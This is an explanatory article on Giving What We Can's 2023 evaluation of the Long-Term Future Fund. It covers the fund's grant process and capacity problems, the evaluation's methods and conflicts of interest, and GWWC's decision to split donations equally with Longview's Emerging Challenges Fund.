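# Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund

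## The fund, its donors and the plan to evaluate evaluators (to early 2023)

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is an organisation that encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity and recommends where to give it. It relies on what it calls evaluators, organisations that recommend charities or make grants with the aim of doing the most good, instead of studying individual charities itself. In November 2023 GWWC published its first evaluations of these evaluators. The six it examined included the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made mostly small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide disaster from causes such as advanced AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, GWWC recommended the fund to donors but criticised its record-keeping and speed. The fund closed in August 2026.

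About 600 people took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge in 2023 and about 900 in 2024, according to its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation*. The organisation hopes eventually to have a million pledgers giving $3 billion a year. Donors can give through its website to the programmes it recommends and to a wider list that it hosts but does not recommend.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, began in 2017 and manages four funds for donors who would rather have someone else pick the recipients. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. EA Funds and GWWC had the same parent charity, Effective Ventures, but separate management.

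In its first two rounds, the LTFF gave mainly to established organisations and explained little about its grants. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) described the fund under its next team, which included Oliver Habryka, as "a different, more active beast", with more grants, more speculative ones and longer public write-ups. In one round from that time, the fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees after a mixture of independent voting and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

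Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the three fixed rounds a year with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. Bergal (2023) reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant fell slightly, from about $38,000 to about $35,000, so all the growth in spending came from the larger number of grants. EA Funds puts the fund's lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million, so the year to March 2023 accounts for roughly a quarter of the money.

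Most recipients were individuals or very young projects. Daniel Filan got $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of a podcast about AI risk research. The Alignment Research Center got $72,000 for a retreat, and David Krueger got $200,000 for computing and stipends in his new research group at Cambridge. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, got $316,000. The fund's official remit was humanity's long-term future in general, but in its later years it spent mostly on AI.

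### How an application became a grant

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), from the Long-Term Future Fund, presents fictitious applications that the fund's managers blended from real ones. In one, a doctoral student in physics asks for $7,500 to live on for four months while moving into AI safety.

The chair assigned the application to one fund manager, the "principal investigator". That manager read it, asked the student questions, perhaps checked references, and weighed the likely benefits against the drawbacks and the cost, then scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it, and it passed if the average exceeded a threshold. The chair and then outside advisers reviewed the assessment, and the chair sent the student a decision, subject to a legal check. The legal check probably stopped very few grants. At ARM Fund, a sister fund that drew on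 LTFF managers and used the same scale, almost all approved applications pass the final review, which is mainly concerned with charity law, according to its *Our grantmaking process*.

The scores were less precise than the scale suggests. Managers tried to judge how likely an application was to clear the threshold rather than calculate how much good each dollar would do. If an application was plainly good or bad, they took little care over the exact number. Bergal wrote that by 2023, a single manager assessed most applications by default, with the chair giving them a second look. The "average" score for these applications rested on one person's judgement. She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

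The threshold depended on how much money was available. It was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. To show donors what this meant, the managers ranked six months of applications by score and worked out which ones the fund could support with different budgets. This describes marginal cost-effectiveness, which is how much good the next dollar would do rather than the average dollar already spent.

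| Budget for six months | Score needed | Fictitious grant that the extra money would allow |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a computer science PhD to look for new ways in which AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | The physics student's four months ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Translation of a blog series, "Most Important Century", into Spanish ($15,000) |
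| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A project-management workshop for staff of longtermist organisations ($10,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel to present a paper that the managers do not think especially valuable ($2,000) |

In August 2023 the fund would have given money to the student but not the translators. The list also gives a rough idea of the fund's room for funding, or how much more it could spend without a sharp fall in the quality of its grants. The managers' examples suggest that quality stayed reasonably good up to about $5 million per half-year and declined after that, although the post is a fundraising document and its examples leave out most of what a manager would want to know about the applicant.

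### Too many applications, too few hours

The LTFF deliberately used part-time managers. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the announcement of August 2026, the reasoning was that people who spend most of their time running organisations, doing safety research or working on policy should be better judges of such work than full-time grantmakers. But their other jobs limited their time for the fund, which Bergal put at usually three to ten hours a week, and possibly less by 2023. Bergal herself worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation and the fund's biggest institutional supporter. Five permanent managers left during her time at the fund, mostly to concentrate on their main work. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public discussion opened by Zhang (2023), one manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time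 staff.

Applicants waited a median of 29 days for a reply between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which suggests a minority of very long delays. Bergal took much of the blame, and she thought a group of part-timers with no real line management was a poor structure for a fund with rolling deadlines. A former manager replied with a different worry, that money was moving mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

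Bergal also stopped requiring detailed payout reports, which had explained individual grants, and replaced them with a public database. She let some grantees stay out of public view altogether. She defended both decisions by arguing that the managers' time was better spent making more good grants, but conceded that others might reasonably disagree. Donors could no longer see most of the reasoning for and against grants that managers kept on file. The fund did publish a new payout report in the summer of 2023.

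The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a major source of grants in the same field. As a result, more people applied to the LTFF, while donations to it were falling. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and the two organizations now wanted more distance from each other. Bergal was to step down as chair, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match of two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months.

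In *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds and was its only full-time employee, believed the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar. He expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000. That left $640,000 a month unfunded, or $3.84 million over six months. In an appeal on 29 August, Linch Zhang and Parikh (2023) gave a slightly larger figure of $4.1 million, mainly because they added a share of running costs. In the same appeal, Habryka called the next $1.3 million among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of much beyond $2 million and had reservations about the fund's future.

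Donors responded quickly, giving about $1.1 million by 13 September, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang judged that the fund was "no longer very funding constrained". That was optimistic, since the money would support about $550,000 a month, little more than half the target. By 21 December donations had used up the match.

### Why GWWC turned to the evaluators

Nobody at GWWC had examined the fund's process in any depth before 2023. GWWC kept a list of "trusted evaluators", which it now explains it chose by their public reputation among people who promote effective giving and by whether their stated approach seemed to fit its donors' goals. The LTFF had a good reputation. Even *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, which launched what later became the Emerging Challenges Fund, a fund for catastrophic risks run by the advisory group Longview Philanthropy, called the LTFF an excellent option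 for donors who already knew the field well. But reputation is a weak guide in a small community where the same people fund, advise and employ one another, and a fund can keep a good reputation for some time after its staff and workload have changed.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) announced a new research direction at the end of 2022. *Evaluating the evaluators* listed more than 40 organisations and projects that identified effective charities or raised money for them. Over 25 of these did no research of their own and relied mainly on three evaluators: GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge. Fundraisers seemed to choose evaluators by reputation, personal trust or habit. GWWC proposed to examine the evaluators' methods, starting in 2023, and to promote the recommendations of those that met a certain standard. GWWC had a research team of two at the time and warned that the first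 year's checks might fall short of the full "quality check" it intended.

One reader asked where this would end, since somebody would presumably have to evaluate GWWC too. GWWC answered that each layer of checking should be useful enough to justify the work. Charities already report on themselves, but evaluators are useful because there are so many charities and so little independent information about how they compare. GWWC thought a second layer, which evaluates the evaluators, was worthwhile because dozens of fundraisers were now choosing among them. It did not think a third was worthwhile, because at most one organisation was working in the second. This is a sensible answer about whether more checking is worth the effort, but it still leaves donors trusting GWWC's judgement. GWWC said that it did not want to be the only organisation doing such work forever.

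### The review that already existed

In June 2021 Sempere published a review of grants the LTFF made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. GWWC has said that before its project "there were no independent evaluations of evaluators' work", which is too strong, at least for the LTFF.

He assessed 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. For each grant he assessed, he briefly searched Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and asked whether the grantee had achieved the stated purpose or something about as valuable. He meant the exercise to be quick and mostly did not contact grantees.

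| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first sight. That is close to the share of the money that went to grants in the top two rows, about 41%. By number, 11 of the 23 grants succeeded, or 48%. He could find little about six of the others. The rate stays at 48% if all six failed and rises to 74% if all six succeeded. He followed up some of the obscure cases and learned that certain grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so 48% is probably too low.

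It is also unclear what rate a donor should want. The LTFF practised hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Sempere said his figures might show that the fund took the right amount of risk, though one reader thought it took too little. The categories cannot settle this because they do not measure the size of a success. One of the two assessments he made public concerned Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said he did not know whether the viewers went on to do anything useful.

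He kept the other grant-by-grant assessments private to spare people who had taken a risk and failed. He showed the assessments to some of the fund's managers, but outsiders could not check his ratings. He also studied results, whereas a donor in 2023 would have wanted to know how the current managers chose among current applications, and by then the team and the workload were very different. Elsewhere on the same page, Giving What We Can makes the narrower, fair claim that there were no independent evaluations that it, donors or other organisations "could rely on".

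Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had done such a review before him. Two years later, in their August 2023 appeal, Zhang and Parikh reported that they were working with outside investigators to evaluate the fund's past grants.

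## How the evaluation was carried out (2023)

### Choosing the fund

GWWC had time for only a handful of evaluations in 2023, so it surveyed 16 likely users about which ones they wanted. These were organisations that promote effective giving, mostly the larger national fundraisers, and not all of them let GWWC publish their names. One question asked which evaluator they did not yet rely on but might start to use after a favourable review. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) states that six of the 16 named Longview. Only the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, got more votes. Michael Townsend, a GWWC researcher, wrote both the Longview report and the one on the LTFF.

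The survey was one of several considerations. GWWC also wanted to examine the evaluators its donors already supported most and those behind its earlier recommendations. EA Funds was in the second group too, because *Announcing GWWC's new giving recommendations* listed it as one of five trusted evaluators.

GWWC decided to examine two evaluators in each of three cause areas. This would allow comparisons, and the surveyed organisations preferred careful work on a few evaluators to quick work on many. GWWC chose GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute in global health, Animal Charity Evaluators and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund in animal welfare, and Longview and the LTFF in global catastrophic risks.

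That left no room for Founders Pledge, another trusted evaluator, which ran its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. As Hoeijmakers, Giving What We Can and colleagues (2023) explained in *AMA*, a public question session that November, GWWC's donors had given most to the LTFF, so more was at stake there. Longview had done well in the survey. GWWC hoped to evaluate Founders Pledge's fund the following year. Until then it would not use Founders Pledge's research for its recommendations, and it dropped several charities that it had previously recommended because a trusted evaluator had. A fund could therefore be missing from the new list simply because GWWC had not evaluated it.

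Starting with the funds donors already use is a sensible way to protect the most money, but it favours established funds. GWWC's past endorsement of EA Funds was presumably one reason its donors gave to the LTFF.

### From starting questions to cruxes

Before looking at any evaluator, the research team wrote a long list of questions, which Townsend included as an appendix. They covered an evaluator's values, its methods and its conduct:

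| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Worldview | Whose interests does the evaluator try to serve, and does it give some more weight than others? |
| Focus on impact | Does it look at how past recommendations turned out and change its approach as a result? |
| Method | Does it have a clear bar for recommendations and a transparent test of whether a candidate meets it? |
| Resources | How much staff time goes into each step? |
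| Incentives | Could fundraising or other goals get in the way of good recommendations? |
| Transparency | How much of its reasoning does it share? |

The team did not expect to answer every question. Some were about areas where the LTFF's difficulties were already public, such as staff time and explaining grants. Another was how many candidates drop out at each stage. The LTFF's published totals imply about three grants for every ten applications, but they do not show whether the managers chose the right applications to fund.

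Giving What We Can used the list to make its first requests for information. After reading the replies, the researchers tried to identify the cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers would change their decision. Some cruxes were broad, such as whether the Animal Welfare Fund's review and grading seemed to track marginal cost-effectiveness. For the Happier Lives Institute, the researchers set narrower questions.

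The researchers then sent the cruxes to the evaluator with more specific questions, and sometimes changed the cruxes after hearing back. They investigated, asked more questions and revised their view until they felt able to justify a decision. They shared their thinking with the evaluator as they went, because they wanted to avoid surprises and to help evaluators improve as well as judge them.

Staff at a fund know its process better than any outsider, so this arrangement lets them correct mistakes early, but it also gives them some influence over which questions the evaluators treat as important. Outside reviewers could have balanced this influence, but in the Longview evaluation they joined only once there was a draft to review. Townsend wanted to involve them earlier in future.

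GWWC prioritised usefulness, transparency and justifiability over covering everything or treating every evaluator identically, so the researchers could stop once they had enough to make a decision. They left the Happier Lives Institute evaluation unfinished because they did not think completing it would be worthwhile. This approach used a small team efficiently, but it makes the six evaluations hard to compare point by point, because the researchers investigated different things to different depths in each.

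### The bar for a recommendation

GWWC first planned to ask whether an evaluator "reliably recommended and/or granted to the most cost-effective funding opportunities", judged from some sufficiently plausible worldview. External reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet this standard if it was read literally. Showing that a fund's grants are the most cost-effective would require comparing them with every other use of the money.

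GWWC conceded that it had used "most cost-effective" in a confusing way. It had meant, roughly, that no other option it had evaluated was clearly better, based on what could be expected in advance. Because that explanation was too long, GWWC wrote in its reports that it selected the evaluators it thought "best able to help donors maximise their impact". An ordinary reader would probably take that phrase to mean something closer to "most cost-effective" than to GWWC's explanation.

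The literal reading required a fund to be better than every alternative, while GWWC's reading required only that it not be clearly worse than the alternatives GWWC had examined. For global catastrophic risks, GWWC had examined only one other fund, so Founders Pledge's fund could have been better than both without affecting the result. Two funds could also both pass because GWWC could not tell which was better. Poor evidence can therefore help a fund, since the less a researcher knows, the harder it is to call any alternative clearly better.

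In the question session, Townsend said that an evaluator's recommendations might be the best available even if GWWC was not particularly impressed by its work. For example, the only evaluator in a cause area might need to do just well enough that, on some plausible worldview, following its advice was still better than giving to the best evaluator in another area. GWWC left donors to choose between the areas. Townsend also acknowledged that GWWC had no strong justification for which worldviews it counted as plausible enough, beyond the research team's judgement and other organisations' work.

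There is still a good case for a relative bar. A donor who has decided to spend $1,000 on reducing catastrophic risks needs to know which available option looks best. A relative bar can also be demanding when the alternatives are strong. GWWC did not recommend Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme because the Animal Welfare Fund seemed slightly better, and said it might have recommended the programme if that fund had not existed.

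As well as making comparisons, GWWC in effect applied a minimum standard, although it did not say exactly where the minimum lay. It declined to use Animal Charity Evaluators' list of recommended charities because the process behind the list did not measure marginal cost-effectiveness well enough.

A donor can learn little from a recommendation under this bar about how good a fund is in absolute terms, or how it compares with a recommended fund in another cause area. Hoeijmakers and colleagues write that GWWC could accurately say it used the best evaluators it knew of and had looked into, but not that these were the best evaluators.

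### Time, expertise and access

GWWC spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, or one working week for two people. Planning, internal discussion and correspondence took up a lot of that time. Even ten eight-hour days spent only on reading the files for the LTFF's 263 grants from the year to March 2023 would have allowed about 18 minutes per grant and left no time for rejected applications. An evaluation on this scale could examine the fund's general process and some of its decisions, but could not audit a full year of them.

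The timetable was also difficult for evaluators. In a reply to Giving What We Can's announcement, Animal Charity Evaluators complained mildly of "demanding deadlines" that fell while it was finishing its yearly recommendations. The LTFF's part-time managers probably also had little spare time.

Townsend and his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers had some experience of grantmaking and evaluation in global catastrophic risks, but no deep knowledge across the field. This mattered because the fund spent most of its money on AI safety. A generalist can check whether a fund manager considered the obvious objections to an application and whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given, but will find it much harder to tell whether a proposed line of AI research is promising.

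Townsend described this problem in his account of a technical grant by Longview. He could find no serious gaps in the argument for the grant, but had to defer to Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. To make up for its lack of expertise, GWWC asked outside reviewers for comments, but it had only limited help from outside experts for the LTFF.

GWWC also had limited access to information about the LTFF, partly because the fund had never prepared for this kind of scrutiny. Confidentiality restricted what GWWC could publish, so donors had to trust its judgement of material they could not see. GWWC had to rely on what the fund had written down and could share, which is a particular problem when fund managers keep brief records. If a file contains two sentences in favour of a grant, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the manager thought about it for five minutes or had known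 the applicant's work for years.

Even with full access, GWWC would have struggled to estimate how much good the grants had done. It could check GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations, which draw on well-developed global health research, but experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant is good or bad on balance. Much of the work is new, there are no widely accepted measures of success, and feedback is hard to find. A stipend for a student moving into AI safety might take years to have an effect, and if it helped prevent a disaster, nobody would observe the disaster that was avoided.

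Sempere had the same difficulty reviewing older LTFF grants. GWWC had to treat a sound process and sensible reasoning as signs that the results would be good. This inference is reasonable but weak, because well-informed people in the field reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

Giving What We Can described its early evaluations as a "minimum-viable-product version", a basic first attempt that it intended to improve.

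### Conflicts of interest

GWWC and EA Funds still shared a legal parent when GWWC evaluated the LTFF. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) lists both as projects of the charity, along with Longview, which left on 1 February 2024. Each project's own director ran it from day to day, but a single board of trustees governed the whole charity. Open Philanthropy, which supported the LTFF, was also one of the charity's main sources of income.

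In November 2023, the month GWWC published its evaluations, the trustees decided to turn all the projects into independent organisations, which they expected to take one to two years. GWWC later registered its own charity in the United States and began doing the same in Britain and Canada. The separation came too late to make the 2023 evaluation more independent.

GWWC also collected donations for the fund it was assessing. From late 2021, it took over EA Funds' donation platform while EA Funds concentrated on grantmaking (Giving What We Can, 2022). GWWC had also already vouched for EA Funds as a trusted evaluator, so a negative evaluation would have reflected poorly on its own earlier advice.

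One reader asked what would happen if GWWC concluded that another grantmaker within Effective Ventures was spending money badly. Replying in *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds*, Hoeijmakers, Townsend and colleagues (2023) acknowledged the conflict of interest but said there was no pressure to recommend EA Funds. They noted that the projects had separate management and that GWWC did not recommend two of EA Funds' other funds. They also hoped that GWWC's published criticisms of the LTFF and the Animal Welfare Fund would show that it was not holding back.

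The criticisms are decent evidence of independence, but the two missing recommendations are not, because GWWC had not yet evaluated those funds. GWWC recommended all three of the funds it evaluated within Effective Ventures, so donors had not yet seen it turn down a sister project. Outside Effective Ventures, GWWC continued to rely on GiveWell, declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators and did not finish evaluating the Happier Lives Institute. Six cases are far too few to show bias, and the evaluators differed in many other ways.

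Another conflict of interest concerned Longview directly, but could have worked against the LTFF. GWWC compared the LTFF with only one other fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which GWWC had started in 2022. GWWC had asked Longview to choose the fund's grants and had written its public reports. Partway through the evaluation, GWWC gave up its role in the fund's communications, and Longview took full ownership.

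## What it found and what it recommended (November 2023)

GWWC recommended the LTFF to donors as a "top-rated fund". It also decided to split the money in the Risks and Resilience Fund, its new fund for reducing catastrophic risks, equally between the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. GWWC explained its decision at length in *Evaluation report: EA Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) and more briefly on its website. This account draws on the brief version and on Townsend's comparison of the two funds in his Longview report.

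### The case for the fund

Giving What We Can judged that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for selecting among them. Both affect marginal cost-effectiveness because an extra dollar goes to the best application the fund would otherwise turn down. If the applicants are strong, good projects remain when the budget runs out, and a sound process helps the fund choose the best of them next.

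GWWC's summary has no figures for applicant quality, but two of the fund's managers had described it in the August appeal by Zhang and Parikh. Lawrence Chan, who worked on safety standards for AI companies, had assessed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, a much larger share than the fund was on course to support. Habryka thought the applications from former SERI MATS participants who wanted money to continue their research were better than usual. Both managers were helping to raise money, so their praise deserves some scepticism, though Habryka was open about his doubts in the same appeal.

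GWWC itself praised only the LTFF's "basic" process. It judged the Animal Welfare Fund's recent marginal grants good enough and found that Longview's process had generally worked as intended in the grants it examined, but its summary has no equivalent statement about the LTFF's grants. GWWC seems to have based its recommendation more on the fund's circumstances than on grants it had checked and found good, perhaps because the fund's files did not contain enough to check.

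GWWC also thought that the fund's significant room for funding made donations more likely to be cost-effective. A fund with more money than good applications would have to save an extra dollar or spend it on something weak, but the LTFF was short of money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that Zhang put the gap at $450,000 a month in September. On 16 November, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) used fictional examples to describe the most promising applications the fund was turning down for lack of money.

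The fund could be short of grantmakers, as GWWC thought, and still make good use of more money. Extra money is little use to a fund that cannot get through its applications, but the managers had already assessed the ones they were rejecting for lack of money. With another $500,000, they could have lowered the threshold and approved some of these with little further work. The funding gap does not show that the unfunded projects were good, however, since a fund with poor projects can have a gap too.

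Finally, GWWC knew of no clearly better way for donors to reduce catastrophic risks, partly because there were few options. Townsend named four other funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund. Of these, as far as he knew, only Manifund was open to ordinary donors. It is a platform where people fund projects directly, and it does no expert evaluation itself. GWWC had not yet examined Founders Pledge's fund.

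### Thin records and slow replies

GWWC wanted the fund to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality" of its recorded grant reasoning and to answer applicants faster. GWWC thought both problems arose mainly because the fund's grantmaking capacity had not kept up with the rise in applications.

For one grant made several years earlier, Longview had written down the main arguments against it and forecast what the grantee would achieve. Townsend looked up the results and found that the grantee had done at least as well as the forecasts implied. Nobody can make that check if a manager leaves only a few sentences of approval. Written records also help a fund with high turnover, because a manager deciding whether to renew a grant may never have met the colleague who approved it.

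Donors relied on the judgement of the LTFF's managers, and without the reasoning behind it, they could assess that judgement only by reputation or results. "Diversity" probably refers to the range of views or considerations on file. If so, it would be a particular concern at the LTFF, where one manager usually assessed an application alone, because a single opinion does not show whether a colleague would have disagreed.

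Fuller records would have taken a small part-time team a lot of time, though. If each grant had needed an extra five hours, the 263 grants in the year to March 2023 would have taken about 1,300 more hours, or some eight months of full-time work for one person. Longview also tended to write less about its smaller grants, which Townsend did not necessarily see as a fault. A short note is reasonable for a grant of a few thousand dollars, but much harder to defend for the $316,000 that the LTFF gave to SERI MATS.

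Slow replies mainly hurt applicants. Someone who has asked for four months' living costs cannot safely leave a job until the fund answers. The SERI MATS applications that Habryka praised were also highly time-sensitive. If such people give up and take other work, this also hurts donors, because the fund loses the strong applicants that were one of GWWC's main reasons for recommending it.

A manager who writes more about each application will answer fewer of them in a week, so the fund needed more people or fewer applications to write more without slowing down. GWWC noted that the fund knew about its capacity problem and was working on it. In August, Zhang and Parikh had said they aimed to double the fund's staff. They were also looking for a new chair, so GWWC was recommending the fund based on the previous team's work while the fund's leadership was changing.

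### Comparison with the Emerging Challenges Fund

Townsend also compared the LTFF with the Emerging Challenges Fund. The two funds worked on many of the same risks but made very different kinds of grants. The table gives his main points, with figures added for grant size.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI grants | Higher | Lower, since it aimed to support several causes |
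| Usual recipients | Individuals and new or small projects | Larger organisations |
| Average size | About $35,000 per grant (year to March 2023) | About $130,000 per recipient (2024) |
| Time per grant | Less, because of the high volume | More, with fuller explanations |
| Funding bar | Explicit score and threshold | Informal ranking, with no fixed bar |
| Chance that another funder would have paid | Lower | Higher |
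| Public reports | Less information, but more even-handed | More information, but little of the case against |
| Grantmaking process | More room for improvement | Less room for improvement |

Longview's list of 2024 grants includes $150,000 for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government. Around the time of the evaluation, the LTFF gave one person $6,000 for a month-long review of research on in-context learning, in which AI models pick up a task from examples in their instructions. Longview and the LTFF did not always differ much in their AI spending. Of the roughly $1.3 million on Longview's 2024 list, $733,000 went to six European civil society organisations for work on the EU's AI Act.

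Townsend asked Longview why, unlike the LTFF, it had no explicit funding bar. Longview replied that keeping a bar up to date would take time away from finding and assessing grants. It added that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and would reconsider if the number grew. This persuaded Townsend that Longview might be right not to have one. The LTFF needed a fixed threshold more, because it had to decide on applications as they arrived, without knowing which others would come later.

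A donation's effect depends partly on whether another funder would have paid anyway. If the Emerging Challenges Fund gives $150,000 to an organisation that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported, Open Philanthropy has $150,000 left for something else, so the donor has in effect paid for Open Philanthropy's next project. On its donor page *Emerging Challenges Fund*, GWWC described this as a good thing, but warned that donors whose values differ from the major funders' might disagree. Longview might also be better placed than the other funder to support a particular grantee.

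The LTFF was more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen. This is an advantage if the work is good, but other funders may pass over a project because it is weak. Donations to the LTFF could also displace other funding. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that under Open Philanthropy's old fixed grants, an extra dollar from a donor could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. They expected the new matching arrangement to make this less likely.

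GWWC was largely to blame for the one-sided public reports on the Emerging Challenges Fund, because it had written them. In almost every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning, Longview had considered possible downsides or the case against the grant, but GWWC had left this out of the public reports. The LTFF published less about its grants, but Townsend thought what it published was more balanced.

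### Why GWWC did not rank the funds

Townsend thought Longview had the better process, but did not conclude that its fund made more cost-effective grants. To see why, suppose a careful fund reliably produces three units of good per dollar, while a hurried fund makes riskier grants that produce eight units per dollar when they succeed and nothing when they fail. If half of those grants succeed, the hurried fund averages four units per dollar and is the better choice, but if only a quarter do, it averages two and is worse. GWWC did not have these numbers for either fund, and grants that address different catastrophic risks are hard to compare.

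In 2022, Townsend suggested that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might be more cost-effective than the typical grant he expected from the Emerging Challenges Fund. After studying both funds in more depth, he no longer thought so.

GWWC was more willing to rank funds in animal welfare, where it put the Animal Welfare Fund ahead of Movement Grants based on several indirect signs of marginal cost-effectiveness. It probably gave less weight to Longview's better process because the LTFF and Longview were choosing from different kinds of projects, while the two animal funds were doing similar work, which made a weakness in one easier to interpret. Better paperwork for a large organisation is little help in judging the value of supporting an unknown researcher. GWWC had also helped to create the Emerging Challenges Fund, so it would have needed strong evidence to put that fund first.

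This position is defensible, but it means the better process doesn't affect where the money goes. Good process was one of GWWC's main reasons for recommending each fund, so it should presumably also matter when comparing them. GWWC could reasonably have said that it slightly preferred Longview for its process and the LTFF for funding work that others would not, and that it did not know which mattered more.

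### Half each

GWWC explained on its donor page *Risks and Resilience Fund* that donors had often been unsure how to choose between top-rated funds in the same area. The new fund was meant to give them a single default option. GWWC's researchers could not choose between the two funds either, so they planned to divide the money equally until their next evaluation.

If a donor gave $1,000, the LTFF would receive $500, enough for about two and a half days of the $6,000 literature review. The Emerging Challenges Fund would receive the other $500, or one three-hundredth of a grant the size of Horizon's. If Open Philanthropy would have paid for that grant anyway, the second $500 would in effect support whatever Open Philanthropy funded next.

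Being unable to rank two funds does not by itself lead to an equal split. Let *a* be the good that an extra dollar is expected to do at the LTFF, *b* the good it is expected to do at the Emerging Challenges Fund, and *x* the share that goes to the LTFF. The gift is then expected to do this much good:

1,000 × [*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*]

The donor should give everything to the LTFF if *a* is larger than *b*, and everything to the other fund if *b* is larger. If they are equal, every split is equally good, including half each.

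Diminishing returns could change this. If a large gift used up one fund's best opportunities, sending some of the money to the other would make sense. But Townsend did not expect GWWC's donations to have much effect on either fund's ability to make good grants in the short term. The first payments, in early 2024, support his expectation. The two funds shared $111,248 and £15,807, so the LTFF received roughly $65,000, less than 7% of the $1 million it had hoped to spend each month. Townsend said that GWWC might change the split if its donations became a large part of either fund's grantmaking.

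Some donors may want to split their money to reduce risk. Suppose one fund would do ten units of good with $1,000 and the other two, and the donor has no idea which is which. Choosing one gives an even chance of ten or two, an average of six, while splitting the gift evenly guarantees six. A cautious donor might prefer the split, but a donor who only wants to do the most good on average has no reason to. Anyone supporting the LTFF's speculative grants has also already accepted much bigger risks.

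A better argument for the equal split is that GWWC was managing money for many people with different views. Giving one fund 70% or all of the money would have implied a judgement that GWWC could not justify. An equal split was easy to explain and did not favour the fund that GWWC had helped to create. When a reader asked in the research team's question session what GWWC would suggest to someone with $1 million and no preferred cause, Townsend similarly recommended dividing it equally among GWWC's three cause area funds. He acknowledged that this was not the optimal way to deal with moral uncertainty. He would probably have given all of his own donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund.

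A donor with a firm view on any of the differences between the funds has less reason to accept the default. Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest risk and wants to support people Open Philanthropy might miss would probably do better to give directly to the LTFF. GWWC described the differences partly so that donors could make this kind of choice.

Open Philanthropy's matching offer might also have swayed an undecided donor, since $500 given directly to the LTFF in November 2023 appeared to bring in another $1,000. In fact, an extra $500 only exhausted the match slightly sooner, but donors could not have known this.

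### An objection to the split in animal welfare

GWWC planned to divide its Effective Animal Advocacy Fund in the same way, with half for the Animal Welfare Fund and half for The Humane League's campaigns to make companies treat chickens better. A reader called James, commenting on GWWC's announcement, found this "very bizarre". He argued that if GWWC trusted the Animal Welfare Fund, it should let that fund manage all the money. The fund could still support The Humane League if it thought the campaigns were the best use of the next dollar.

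GWWC replied that it could not justify ranking either the Animal Welfare Fund or the campaigns above the other. It thought the fund would use extra money well, but had found significant room for improvement and did not want to defer to the fund on everything. GWWC added that someone could just as easily argue for giving all the money to The Humane League instead. The campaigns had some independent evidence, which many of the fund's projects lacked, and some donors trusted individual grantmakers' judgement less.

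James also worried that GWWC was favouring work that was easy to measure. GWWC admitted some bias of this kind. It had not done its own evaluation of The Humane League, and relied on a recommendation from Animal Charity Evaluators, a referral from Open Philanthropy and two older research reports. It chose The Humane League's campaigns over Animal Charity Evaluators' other recommendations because enough evidence on them happened to be available. It expected the current campaigns to be less cost-effective than those of 2016 and 2017, which the older reports had studied.

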